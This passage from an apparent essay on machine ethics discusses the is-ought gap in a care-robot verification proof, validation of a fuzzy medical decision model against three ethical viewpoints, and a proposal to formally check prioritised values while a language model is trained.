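Another objection, which applies even to the simplest robot, is that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Many philosophers hold this view. Kim and colleagues adopt Daniel Singer's careful version, in which no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion.

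The care-robot proof illustrates this. Without line 5, none of the premises contains the word "Permitted", so if they are true in a model, they remain true whichever actions we count as permitted in it. They therefore cannot prove that the robot may give the drug, or that it may not. The word "relevantly" excludes trivial cases. For example, "p is allergic" implies "p is allergic or the robot may not give p penicillin", which contains a moral term but does not help decide what to do.

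Formal verification does not have to cross this gap, because line 5 openly states a moral premise. Someone who thinks the premise is wrong can accept every inference in the proof and still reject the verdict. This is a good reply, but it leaves open why anyone should accept line 5. Kim and colleagues raise the same problem for machines that learn their values from human behaviour. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values makes the argument valid, but that premise then needs justifying. They refer readers to the philosophical literature for a full defence of their own principles.

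The moral premise may also be harder to spot than it seems. Line 2, which looks like medical knowledge, classifies every allergic reaction as harm. Whether a brief rash is bad enough to count as harm is partly a moral judgment, and a pharmacist might make it without noticing. The reply works only if reviewers check every premise for moral assumptions.

### Validation against several viewpoints

If people disagree about the right principle, one group of experts is an unreliable standard for validation. In 2025, Dyoub and Lisi tested their fuzzy rules for a patient who refuses medicine against a single reference model, and only the module that calculates risk was implemented in software. In *fEDM+* (2026), they implement the whole decision model and compare it with three reference models, each representing a different viewpoint.

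In the test case, the risk of harm was 63.1%, and the model recommended trying again immediately. The table shows how closely this recommendation matched each viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Viewpoint | Highest priority | Expected action | Similarity | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | Autonomy | Try again later | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Clinician | Avoiding harm | Try again now | 0.81 | 0.85 |
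| Hospital ethics board | Doing good | Try again later | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The model missed all three thresholds, even though the clinician wanted the same action. Dyoub and Lisi propose to fix this by changing the rules' certainty factors, which determine each rule's weight. They would raise the factor for trying again now from 0.9 to 0.95 and the factor for trying again later from 0.7 to 0.9.

Dyoub and Lisi also describe a simpler test, in which a patient at low risk refuses the medicine and the patient advocate requires "accept the refusal" to have a degree above 0.70. The model multiplies the degree of the weakest condition, 0.8, by a certainty factor of 0.8, which gives only 0.64. Raising the factor to 0.9 gives 0.72, and the model passes. But this shows only that someone can adjust the model to pass a known test. To find out whether the rules have improved, they would need cases they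 did not use to adjust the model.

Dyoub and Lisi's criterion for success is also rather weak. For each input, the model must match at least one viewpoint closely enough on both the action and the order of the principles. It could match the advocate on some patients and the clinician on others, and so pass even if nobody holding any of the three viewpoints would accept its decisions as a whole. Dyoub and Lisi present the criterion as a way to respect reasonable disagreement, and it does avoid treating every departure from one expert's opinion as an error.

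People still have to write the rules and do much of the checking. Dyoub and Lisi leave automating verification and validation to future work and warn that the number of rules may grow quickly as they add more factors.

### Verification throughout development

*Formal Raising* (October 2026) proposes using formal checks while an AI system is still learning. It builds on "model raising", the idea that a language model should learn values from the start of its training instead of after it has gained its abilities. Developers would write some of these values as properties that a program can check. Each property has a priority, and some are strict rules.

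The paper demonstrates a small C program with five worked examples. When the program compares two actions, it rejects one that breaks a strict rule if the other does not. Otherwise, it finds the highest priority level at which the actions differ and chooses the one with fewer violations there. For example, if an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying violates only truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses the lie without a special exception for attackers. If two actions tie at every level, it reports that it cannot decide.

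Because the properties are in a short table, it is easy to look for cases where they go wrong. Non-discrimination is a strict rule in the table, but protection of life is not, so the program would endanger someone's life rather than discriminate. The table also records only whether an action endangers life, not how many lives. Endangering one person therefore ties with endangering a hundred at the top level, and a minor breach of privacy could decide between them. The paper presents the table as an illustration and does not defend its order. Both problems would be much harder to spot in a model that had learned its priorities from examples.

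The training process is only an outline. One suggestion is to turn the program's verdicts into training examples, and another is to have the program filter a model's proposed actions before the model carries them out. The filter could reliably exclude actions that break a strict rule if an acceptable alternative exists and each action is described accurately. Another part of the system would have to supply these descriptions, including difficult judgments such as whether a message is manipulative. Training on the verdicts could make violations less likely but would offer no comparable guarantee, because a proof that the examples follow the rules does not show that the trained model will.
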